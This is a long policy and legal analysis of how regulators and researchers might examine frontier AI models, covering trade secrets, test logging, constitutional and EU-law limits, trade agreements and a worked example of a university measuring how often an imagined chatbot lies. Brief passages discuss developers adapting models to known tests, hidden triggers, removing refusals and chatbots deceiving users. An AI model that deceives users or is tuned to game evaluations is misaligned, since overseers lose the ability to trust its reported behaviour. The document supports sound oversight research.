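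To convict a federal employee under the Trade Secrets Act, prosecutors must prove that the employee knew the information was confidential, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The Act therefore deters deliberate leaks but does little to prevent careless ones. It covers some private-sector workers on assignment to an agency, but not contractors in general, so an outside specialist who helped CAISI test a model might have only a contractual duty of secrecy. The private auditors in the Illinois law are not federal employees either.

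The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but a second protection, the Act's Exemption 4, allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone else. In 2019 the Supreme Court overturned more than forty years of precedent on the meaning of "confidential", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Before the ruling, companies often had to show that disclosure would probably cause them substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement, which made it easier to keep their information secret.

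Weights that a developer gave CAISI in confidence would almost certainly qualify for the exemption. CAISI's own test results are a harder case, because CAISI produced them. The agency might have to release its conclusions while removing details that reveal how the model works.

Under the voluntary testing framework in Executive Order 14409, developers would provide access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access steals or misuses the model), according to the Federal Register. The order leaves the details to the framework, which has not been published. It also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so any binding protection would have to come from a separate agreement or another law.

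### Why stolen weights would be worse than a leaked document

A document describing how a company trained its model could save a competitor months of research, but the competitor would still need data, engineers and a great deal of computing power to build a similar model. A thief who stole the weights would have the finished model, which takes far less computing power to run than to train, and could remove its safeguards.

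The theft of model weights would also do harm for longer than the theft of earnings information in the EDGAR case. That information lost most of its value within hours, once the companies had published their results. Stolen weights could remain useful until much better models were freely available, and the developer could not recall every copy.

The size of a model's weights makes them easier to protect. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over a gigabit-per-second connection. If the regulator limited outgoing traffic to a megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days, giving security staff time to notice. This limit would do little to protect documents, because a five-megabyte file could still be sent out in 40 seconds.

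A regulator's own findings can be dangerous too. A short report explaining how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers immediately, even if the weights never left the developer.

### Where outsiders should examine a model

Regulators can reduce these risks by choosing where the model stays during a test.

| Arrangement | What a hacker could steal from the regulator | Main problem for testers |
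|---|---|---|
| Testing at the developer's premises | Notes and results | The developer controls the building and equipment |
| Secure remote access | Notes, results and login details | The developer still runs the model |
| Regulator holds a copy | The weights, as well as notes and results | The regulator needs its own secure, powerful computers |

Working at the developer's premises exposes the least information, but testers may find it hard to work privately there. Travel also makes it expensive to repeat tests over several months. On-site security rules, such as the limits on note-taking that Illinois allows, can make an examination less useful.

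Remote access lets testers work from their own offices while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Its safety depends on what the connection allows. If testers can run analyses but not download the weights, someone who steals a tester's password can misuse the model only until the developer or regulator closes the account. The thief may be able to take everything, including the weights, if the connection gives testers the same rights as a senior engineer.

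Holding a copy of the model's weights gives a regulator the most independence. It can test without the developer watching, continue if the developer stops cooperating, and be sure that nobody has replaced the model halfway through the test. But it must then protect the weights against the same attackers as the developer does, often with a much smaller security budget. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could require developers to hand their weights to the Department of Energy, which, unlike most national AI regulators, has long experience of guarding secrets as sensitive as those about nuclear weapons.

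For most tests, remote access without a download option seems the best compromise. A regulator could keep a copy for cases where it suspects the developer of tampering or needs to run classified tests that the developer may not see.

### Whether developers may keep records of the tests

Where an examination takes place also affects who can watch it. Computer systems normally log who connected, when, and what they did. Developers use these logs to detect theft, but regulators worry that the logs will reveal their tests, so the two sides disagreed about the Commission's power to have logging turned off.

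CCIA Europe opposed this power. It argued that turning off logs would conflict with the AI Act's requirement to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattack, and could also conflict with rules that data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators enforce. It proposed instead confidentiality promises and "controlled evaluation environments", separate systems in which testers could work privately while logging continued.

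Uuk supported the power because it would stop developers from adapting their models to the tests. A promise not to look at the logs would offer limited reassurance to a regulator that already suspected the developer of breaking the law.

Both concerns are valid, but they involve different information. To detect theft, a developer mainly needs to know which account connected and how much data left its servers, whereas it needs the questions and answers to adapt its model to a test. For example, testers might send 10,000 questions and receive 50 megabytes of text. A log that recorded only the amount of data would not reveal what they had asked, but the developer could still use it to detect an attempt to download a terabyte of weights.

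Even in a limited log, hundreds of long sessions might suggest to the developer that the Commission was testing the model's hacking skills. A record of which internal files testers opened would reveal much more. The Commission could keep the detailed logs itself and give the developer only security alerts. It would then have to watch those logs constantly, because the developer could no longer notice an intruder using a tester's account.

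The Regulation allows such compromises. The Commission "may" require developers to disable logs, but only "to the extent necessary". It could therefore leave basic security logging on during an ordinary evaluation and demand more privacy when it suspected a developer of cheating.

### Who pays if a regulator loses a secret

Article 78 and the Implementing Regulation do not provide for compensation when a regulator leaks a developer's secrets, but the EU treaties require the Union to make good damage that its institutions cause. The developer would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a causal link between the two. The developer might fail to prove such a breach of a rule if hackers had defeated reasonable defences. A claim against a national regulator would usually depend on that country's law.

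American developers would also struggle to get redress for a leak. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release information. That helps a developer that learns of a planned disclosure, but not one whose weights have already leaked. Such a developer might instead argue that the government had taken its property without compensation.

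An appointed expert may owe damages under a contract, but a firm with ten employees could not pay for the loss of a model that cost billions of dollars to build. Governments could insure experts or agree to cover their losses. This would encourage qualified people to accept the work, and the potential cost would give governments a reason to spend on security.

Compensating the developer would still leave other victims uncompensated. If criminals used a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients would be harmed. Investors who unknowingly sold shares to the EDGAR traders were in a similar position.

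### Whether secrecy keeps findings from the public

Rules that protect companies' secrets can also keep regulators' findings from the public. Uuk pointed out that the draft Implementing Regulation did not require the Commission to publish the outcome of an evaluation, and the final version does not either. Uuk recommended publishing a summary with legitimate trade secrets removed. Without such a summary, journalists, campaigners and the European Parliament would struggle to judge whether the Commission had examined a model properly.

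Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows some disclosure. Regulators keep their right to issue warnings, and the exceptions to trade-secret protection include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. The scientific panel must publish its opinions unless this would disclose business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

Medicines regulation is a useful precedent. The European Medicines Agency holds manufacturers' confidential data but publishes detailed scientific assessments of the medicines it approves. These assessments let doctors and researchers check the agency's reasoning without receiving everything a company submitted. An equivalent report on an AI model could name the version tested, say what access and how much time the testers had, and give the results for each risk.

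The Commission would need to choose the details it publishes more carefully than in a report on a vaccine, because a precise account of a flaw can help people exploit it. It could publish its conclusion immediately and explain how the flaw worked only after the developer had fixed it. For a model whose weights are already public, some details might have to stay secret much longer.

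## Constitutional, trade-secret and treaty limits on compelled access

A developer that does not trust a regulator to keep its secrets may try to block the examination. In the United States, it could argue that a demand for its model is an unreasonable search, takes its property without payment or forces it to speak. In the EU, it could rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Some trade agreements also restrict when governments may demand source code.

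### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, including unreasonable searches of businesses. The leading case on inspections is *New York v. Burger* (1987). In 1982, five police officers asked Joseph Burger, the owner of a Brooklyn junkyard, for his licence and his record of the vehicles he was dismantling. He had neither. Without a warrant, the officers checked serial numbers and found stolen cars. The US Supreme Court upheld the search because vehicle dismantling was a "closely regulated" industry, whose members can expect less privacy.

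Even in such an industry, inspections without a warrant must meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business. The inspections must be necessary, for example because stolen parts would disappear if officers gave a warning. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, by giving owners notice that inspections will occur and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

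In a later case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotels successfully challenged a city rule that required them to record guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Justice Sotomayor wrote for the majority that the rule was unconstitutional because owners had no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, says the decision appears to narrow the exception for such industries.

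AI development could become a fifth closely regulated industry. A footnote in *Burger* suggests that a new industry can qualify if it is as dangerous as nuclear power. But the Court did not consider licensing and sanitary rules enough to qualify hotels. State laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure, so the government's case would be stronger if Congress first created a system of licences and regular inspections.

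Legislators do not need to rely on this exception. *Patel* allows officials to use an administrative subpoena, a written demand that requires no suspicion of a violation, as long as the company can object before it faces a penalty. If the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's fines of at least $1 million a day accumulated during a 30-day hearing, a developer would risk at least $30 million by objecting. It could plausibly argue that it had no real opportunity for review.

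A hearing also gives a dishonest developer time to alter the model. Sotomayor addressed this risk for hotels by saying that officers could guard the register until the hearing. An AI regulator could require the developer to preserve the model and immediately provide a digital fingerprint of its weights.

### When disclosure takes a company's property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety and environmental data for its pesticide applications. The Environmental Protection Agency could disclose much of this data and use it to assess competitors' products.

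Whether the agency owed Monsanto anything depended on the law at the time the company submitted its data:

- Before October 1972, the law neither promised secrecy nor authorised disclosure. Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting secrecy, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- Between 1972 and 1978, the law promised to protect trade secrets. Breaking that promise could require compensation.
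- From October 1978, the law warned companies that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its pesticides, so it could not claim a taking.

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity. The law let the state publish a list if doing so "could" reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, Judge Torruella (2002) concluded that the law took the companies' property because publication would destroy the secrets behind brands worth billions of dollars, for a speculative public benefit. He distinguished the case from Monsanto's because Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use, whereas Massachusetts merely let companies continue to sell a legal product. One of the other two judges agreed with the result but for different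 reasons, so Torruella's reasoning carries less weight than a majority opinion would.

Texas demanded similar lists but prohibited the publication of trade secrets. The same companies complied and never challenged the law, so no court ruled on it. Their compliance suggests that they objected to publication rather than inspection.

A developer's secret weights would probably count as a trade secret. The developer would have a weak takings claim if a regulator examined them in confidence, because it would keep its advantage over competitors. A regulator that published them could owe billions in compensation. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would strengthen the government's position, because a developer would give access in exchange for permission to release its model, much as Monsanto submitted data in exchange for a pesticide registration.

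A developer that won its case might still be unable to block an examination. In Monsanto's case, the Supreme Court overturned an order that had stopped the agency from applying the law, because the company could seek compensation afterwards. But the tobacco companies kept a similar order against Massachusetts.

### Forced speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and four other kinds of content. X, formerly Twitter, sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, concluded in an opinion by Judge Smith that these reports would force companies to reveal their opinions on contested political subjects. The court therefore applied "strict scrutiny", which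 requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict speech no more than necessary, and found that the reporting rules would probably fail. It did not decide whether California could require reports that mentioned no particular kind of content.

A demand for weights is different, because the company can comply without expressing an opinion. The company could argue that weights are speech, as some courts have accepted for source code, but a confidential inspection does not make it say anything to the public. A rule requiring developers to publish their views on political bias in chatbots would be much closer to the law that X challenged.

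A developer has a better argument if the government orders it to create a version of its model with reduced safeguards. In 2016 Apple objected on free speech grounds to an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the government dropped the case before a court ruled on the objection. An AI regulator could avoid this objection by asking for a version the developer already has, or by removing the refusals itself with fine-tuning tools.

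A pending case over California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, could affect disclosure laws much more than testing. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The company argued that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets and was too vague. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face but considers the lawsuit worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

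In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The judge found xAI's property claim unlikely to succeed as presented (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), which leaves room for a claim with better evidence. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

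In its challenge to AB 2013, xAI wants the appeal court to apply strict scrutiny to its speech claim instead of the intermediate test the lower court used. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the appeal judges apply strict scrutiny and find that AB 2013 fails it. The Knight Institute's brief opposing xAI, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems. If xAI wins, California's requirement to publish safety frameworks would be more vulnerable than a right to test models in confidence. A regulator could still publish its own findings, because the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.

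### What a careful US statute would include

A statute that gave a regulator access to weights and reduced-safeguard versions would be easier to defend if it did the following:

- It would name the kinds of access the regulator may demand, the purposes for which it may demand them, and who may carry out the tests.
- It would let the developer object to a judge or another neutral decision-maker within, say, ten days. Fines would begin only after a decision against the developer.
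- It would make the developer preserve the model during the dispute.
- It would keep weights and other trade secrets confidential and provide compensation if the government destroyed their value.
- It would ask for existing reduced-safeguard versions or the tools to make them, without requiring the developer to endorse any statement about risk.

These limits need not delay most examinations. Sotomayor expected few businesses to object to routine demands, but an AI developer has more to lose by handing over its weights than a hotel does by showing its register.

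### Rights under EU law

Article 17 of the EU Charter protects property, including intellectual property, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. Article 7 protects private life and communications, and EU courts have applied it to business premises. Article 8 protects personal data, which matters if testers can read customers' conversations.

Under Article 52, the EU may limit any of these rights if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. A limit is proportionate only if it can achieve a legitimate aim, no milder measure would work equally well, and its burden is reasonable in relation to its benefit.

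Suppose the European Commission wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent. It could probably find out through an API with the filters switched off, so it would struggle to justify demanding a copy of the weights. If it suspects the model has a hidden trigger, it has a good reason to examine the weights, though not necessarily to take a copy away.

A developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. To have the decision suspended in the meantime, it must show that it has a serious case and that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. The court then weighs the developer's interests against the public's. In 2020 the court's president partly suspended a Commission demand for Facebook's internal documents until the two sides had a secure way to handle sensitive personal data. A developer might obtain similar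 conditions on access to customer conversations without stopping the rest of an evaluation.

EU law allows review after an inspection more readily than *Patel* does. In a 2015 case about the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could inspect business premises without a judge's prior approval, because courts could review the inspection fully afterwards. But it annulled two of the inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a suspicion outside the inspection's stated scope. AI evaluators who used a cybersecurity test to search for copyright violations might create the same problem.

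### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Trade negotiators wanted to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over their software as a condition of entering a market. The resulting clauses protect companies from the other countries in an agreement, but not from their own governments. The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, gives the Canadian developer Cohere some protection against American demands for source code, but it doesn't protect OpenAI, an American company, from those demands.

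| Agreement | What governments may not do | Room for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Demand source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Regulators and courts may obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | No express exception for inspections, but the clause excludes software for critical infrastructure, and general exceptions apply |
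| EU–Japan agreement, Article 8.73 | Demand source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Exceptions for competition law, intellectual property and some government purchasing, plus general exceptions |

The CPTPP is a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and, since 2024, the United Kingdom. If Britain gave AISI a legal right to inspect code before a model's release, a Japanese developer could ask its government to object. Britain could then defend the measure under the agreement's general exceptions, for example as necessary to protect health or public order.

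The EU–Japan clause is the hardest to reconcile with the AI Act because it covers more than conditions of sale and has no exception for product safety inspections. The EU would have to rely on the general exceptions, which also require a measure to be necessary. For high-risk systems, national regulators must try other checks before requesting source code, which should help the EU show necessity. No equivalent rule applies when the Commission investigates systemic risk from general-purpose models.

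Weights probably fall outside all three clauses. They are not source code in the ordinary sense, and the USMCA defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps", which poorly describes billions of learned numbers. Giving examiners API access or a version with reduced safeguards reveals no code either. The clauses therefore restrict code review, the part of an examination that usually reveals least about a trained model. Developers normally cannot enforce the clauses themselves, because the agreements leave such disputes to governments.

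In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for a similar clause in digital trade talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), along with proposals to protect cross-border data flows. The Biden administration said it needed room for the domestic debate on regulating technology companies. Supporters of AI and competition rules welcomed the decision, while business groups feared that other governments would force American companies to reveal their code.

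The text that WTO negotiators published in July 2024 contained no source-code clause, and the United States declined to endorse it. The US change of position did not alter the USMCA. The Trump administration returned to the earlier approach in a trade agreement signed with Malaysia in October 2025, which would bar Malaysia from demanding American companies' source code as a condition of doing business there.

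### When the company and its servers are abroad

The European Commission can send a demand to an American developer that sells its model in the EU, wherever the servers are. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, most foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documentation and cooperates with the AI Office, but probably cannot provide access to the model's weights.

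Under international law, the European Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American consent. It can, however, order the developer to provide remote access and fine it for refusing. Courts in EU countries can enforce the fine against the developer's assets there. American courts traditionally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so a developer with no European assets could leave the fine unpaid. The Commission would then have to rely on restricting the model's sale in the EU, which would matter little to a developer with few European customers.

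US law could in some cases make it illegal for a developer to comply with a foreign regulator's demand for access. The Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on foreign nationals using Claude Fable 5 had no public exception for regulators. If a similar order applied during an EU evaluation, the developer would need an American licence before European testers could use the model. Giving foreign nationals access to weights inside the United States could raise the same problem, because US export controls can treat showing them controlled technology as an export.

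The developer would then risk penalties from both governments. Article 101 allows a fine only if the developer acted "intentionally or negligently", and the developer could argue that it did neither because American law left it no choice. The Commission could reply that a company that chooses to sell in Europe must be able to follow European law. Even if the developer escaped a fine, the Commission might restrict a model it could not examine.

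Political pressure is a weaker defence for a developer that refuses access. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. These measures may make the Commission more reluctant to act, but they do not prohibit a developer from cooperating. If the White House merely asked a company to keep European testers out, as it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI, the company would have no obvious legal excuse for refusing the Commission.

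## Should academics and civil society have the same rights?

Despite the legal limits on compelled access, regulators have considerable scope to examine models in confidence. Lawmakers could also give universities, journalists and campaign groups the right to demand access, but so far the EU, China, South Korea and the US states with frontier AI laws have not.

### What outsiders can do today

Under the AI Act, an academic can examine a general-purpose model with the European Commission's powers only if the Commission appoints them. Everyone else can test a model as an ordinary customer and publish the results, which the AI Office or its scientific panel may act on. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice promise evaluators free access after release, but each developer decides who qualifies.

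The EU gives researchers more rights when the company runs an online platform. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can obtain data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is using this right to investigate whether AI-written summaries in Google's search results draw readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

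The right will soon apply to one chatbot, ChatGPT. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI four months to comply, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the rules cover chats that do not search the web. Article 40 also covers data rather than models. A researcher could request data on which news sites ChatGPT cites, but Article 40 does not mention weights, internal signals or versions with reduced safeguards.

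Developers and universities also run voluntary programmes. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten that were open to academics. They offer credits, user accounts or computing time, usually with clear rules on who may apply. Six did not state how long access lasts, and eight or nine did not set out a clear way for winners to use their award without further approval from their own institution.

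Lavinda, a chemist at a US university, won 25 accounts for a research team, but university policy required the IT department to review even free AI tools. Eighteen days after asking for approval, Lavinda had received only an automated ticket. In this one case, a legal right against developers would not have helped, because the university caused the delay.

### What researchers have asked for

Researchers have asked for a right of access and a safe harbour, which are easy to confuse. A right of access would force a developer to provide something it could otherwise withhold, such as a model's internal signals. A safe harbour would stop the developer from suing researchers, or closing their accounts, for testing a product they can already use. A student who tricks a public chatbot into lying needs only a safe harbour, but would also need access to find out whether the chatbot's internal signals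 reveal the lie.

Casper and colleagues made the technical case for deep access in 2024. An outsider who can only send queries cannot study a model separately from its filters. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. They warned that weak audits can do harm by creating false trust, and that early habits of limited access may become permanent rules. But they want this access for auditors and do not propose letting any academic apply for it.

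In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked for researchers to be protected instead. Leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of what safety testing involves, such as getting past a model's refusals. The group knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. In the United States, a developer might also sue researchers under a law against unauthorised computer access or under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections.

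The group wanted developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, report flaws to the developer and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer would not be the only judge of good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

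Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these promises would not prevent criminal prosecution. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures may commit a crime if it does, and only the state can protect them from prosecution.

California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI policy supported independent testing and a safe harbour for outside researchers. SB 53, the law that followed, gave them neither a safe harbour nor a right to test models.

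Newer proposals differ on how open access to models should be. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) recommends a standard clause in terms of service that would allow research on sensitive topics with ethical oversight. Some companies' terms prevent academics from testing how models perform in job interviews or police interviews, although organisations have begun trying AI for both.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as models become more dangerous. Anyone could use weak models anonymously, researchers would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models, for approved purposes. A scheme like this could admit university safety teams but shut out the independent researchers who now test leading models through ordinary accounts.

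### The arguments for a right of access

Regulators have too few people to examine everything that matters, while universities have thousands of researchers who could study questions that no official has thought of. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders had found in released models, including safeguards that failed in less common languages and ways to remove safeguards through developers' fine-tuning services.

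Somebody has to vet the applicants. If the AI Office did so, each application would take staff away from its own examinations. A right of access would save the AI Office work only if another body did most of the vetting.

Several teams are also more likely than one to find a given flaw. If each team has a 40% chance of finding it and they work independently, the chance that at least one of three teams finds it is 78%. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers often learn the same methods and reuse the same tests. A regulator could get this benefit by appointing three teams itself. The stronger reason for letting researchers apply is that they bring their own questions, as AlgorithmWatch did with news sites.

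Academics and civil society groups can check the regulator as well as the developer. The US testing centre reports informally to the White House, according to PBS News, and this has already raised concerns about its independence. If such a centre cleared a favoured company's model, a university with its own right of access could repeat the tests. In the Volkswagen case, university engineers measured the cars' emissions before any regulator accused the company.

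A government could reject applicants who seem likely to criticise it. A right of access would therefore need published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the regulator.

### The arguments against

The most serious objection is that access could be misused. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a version of a model that does not refuse requests to help plan a cyberattack. Opening access to hundreds of research groups would increase the chance of admitting such a person, or of a criminal stealing an honest researcher's password.

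Most research questions do not require the most dangerous kind of access, though. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far the auditor could see inside the model, how many queries they could make and how large a program they could use to analyse the answers.

The first simulated audit measured how differently models treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger analysis program improved the results more than deeper access did. The second tested whether the auditor could detect that a developer had secretly reported the model's answer to a different question. Access to the model's internals was decisive there. A regulator could therefore let many groups study bias through an API and reserve deeper access for the few questions that need it. The models in both simulations were far smaller than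 commercial chatbots, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over.

Theft is a related worry. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible output words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Their argument is persuasive for a handful of auditors, but less so for hundreds of academics, many of whom will later apply for jobs at AI companies. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers and closing accounts automatically when a project ends would reduce the risk but not remove it.

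Developers would also have to pay staff to support the projects. If a company received 200 approved projects a year and each took an engineer two weeks to support, it would need about nine full-time engineers. A company with billions in revenue could afford them, but a small one might not be able to. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a dedicated liaison at each company to save time. A law could also cap the number of projects per developer, although the vetting body would then have to reject some good ones.

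Poor or partisan studies could mislead the public or damage a company unfairly. A campaign group may start with a conclusion, and journalists may report an alarming result before other scientists have checked it. Excluding campaigners would be a clumsy solution, since an organisation with strong opinions can still use sound methods. Vetting could instead focus on methods, security and disclosure of funding. Access rules could also require researchers to publish enough of their data for others to find mistakes, which is more than developers usually do for their internal tests.

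### An example: a university studies deception

The EU's rules on platform data show one way to handle these objections. Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides whether researchers qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. A platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to change the request.

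Suppose the EU extended this approach to models with systemic risk, and a university group wanted to know how often Heron, an imagined chatbot, tells users something that its internal signals indicate is false.

1. **Vetting.** The group applies to a public research funder, which checks its methods, funding and security within 30 days. The AI Office then decides only what access to grant. This differs from the platform rules, under which the regulator does the vetting, but it saves the AI Office work and makes it harder for the Office to exclude its critics. Heron's developer has no say over who qualifies.
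2. **Access.** The group asks for Heron's weights. The AI Office instead grants 13,000 test conversations and internal signals from the layer nearest the model's output. It does not grant a reduced-safeguard version, because the study does not need one.
3. **Hosting.** Heron stays on the developer's servers. The group first develops its software on a mock model, an arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, and then submits it to run on the real one. The developer must keep the tested version available for a year so that others can repeat the study.
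4. **Objections.** The developer argues that the raw signals could help a rival reconstruct part of Heron. An independent engineer agrees. The AI Office changes the terms so that the group's software reads the signals on the developer's servers and returns only a score for each reply. The developer can ask for changes like this one but cannot veto the study. If it refuses access altogether, the Commission can fine it.
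5. **Publication.** The developer gets 30 days to comment on the draft. It may ask the AI Office to remove trade secrets or details that would help attackers, but not conclusions it dislikes. The published paper describes what the AI Office removed.

The third simulation by Goyal and colleagues, in which they tried to detect lies by four large language models, gives some support to the AI Office's decision in the second step. Most of the benefit of deeper access came from the hidden layer closest to the output. Further layers added little, and more queries and computing helped modestly. Up to 3,000 queries per model and a very small analysis program were enough for the experiment.

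Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that the software had not seen during training, although more computing power still did. A group that discovered an unfamiliar kind of lie might need to apply again.

Letting the developer comment could improve the study as well as protect the company. Suppose the group uses 3,000 conversations to train its lie detector and the other 10,000 to measure Heron. In trials, the detector caught 90% of lies but wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies. It flags 585 of the 10,000, and the draft paper reports that Heron lies almost 6% of the time.

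The developer points out that the detector would give the same result if Heron had lied only 100 times, because it would flag 90 of the lies and 495 of the 9,900 honest replies. The corrected rate of lying is 1%, about a sixth of the original figure. The group might have published the wrong figure without the comment period, but a veto might have let the developer suppress the correct one.

The comparison with platform data is imperfect because a platform can often answer a request by sending a file, while Heron's developer has to keep an old model running and help outsiders use it. This makes each project more expensive and strengthens the case for limiting how many a developer must support. The EU would also need new legislation to create such a right.

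### Cheaper alternatives

Governments could get some of the same benefits without giving researchers a right to apply.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing list of experts | The regulator | Experts must wait for an invitation |
| Facility run by the regulator | Researchers, within the facility's rules | Expensive to build and protect |
| Access for replication only | Whoever designed the original test | Misses faults that nobody has tested for |
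| Small public copy of each model | Researchers | The copy may behave differently |
| Safe harbour | Researchers | No access beyond the public product |

The European Commission's optional list of experts costs little, but it does not help a researcher who suspects a problem that the Commission does not want to investigate.

A government facility could hold several companies' models behind the same security and let visiting academics work there. Developers would then have fewer requests to support. The Federation of American Scientists wants to involve federally funded research centres in government cyber testing. One of these centres could host the facility, although the Federation does not propose opening them to outside academics. Keeping the weights of several leading models in one place would make the facility an unusually attractive target for thieves.

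A narrower option is replication, in which an outside team repeats a developer's published test on the same version of the model. This could expose an invented or carefully selected result. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires developers to keep old versions available. But a faithful replication also misses whatever the original test missed. Repeating the standard laboratory test, for example, would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

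*Position* (2025) proposes that every company releasing a frontier model should also have to publish a much smaller version trained with the same data and objectives. Researchers could examine the small model freely, and the company would not have to hand over the more valuable large one. The paper cites evidence that safety methods developed on small models can work on larger ones. Small models are therefore useful for designing fixes, but they may be incapable of the elaborate deception that researchers want to study in large ones.

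A safe harbour is the easiest of these arrangements to introduce because it needs no new facility or list of approved people. Lawmakers could adopt it now and decide later how much access to add.

### Where developers, academics and campaigners stand

The leading developers now support outside evaluation by organisations they choose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Evaluators can study that information and report their conclusions.

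OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that the access fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The agreements limit each evaluator to the access its assessment needs.

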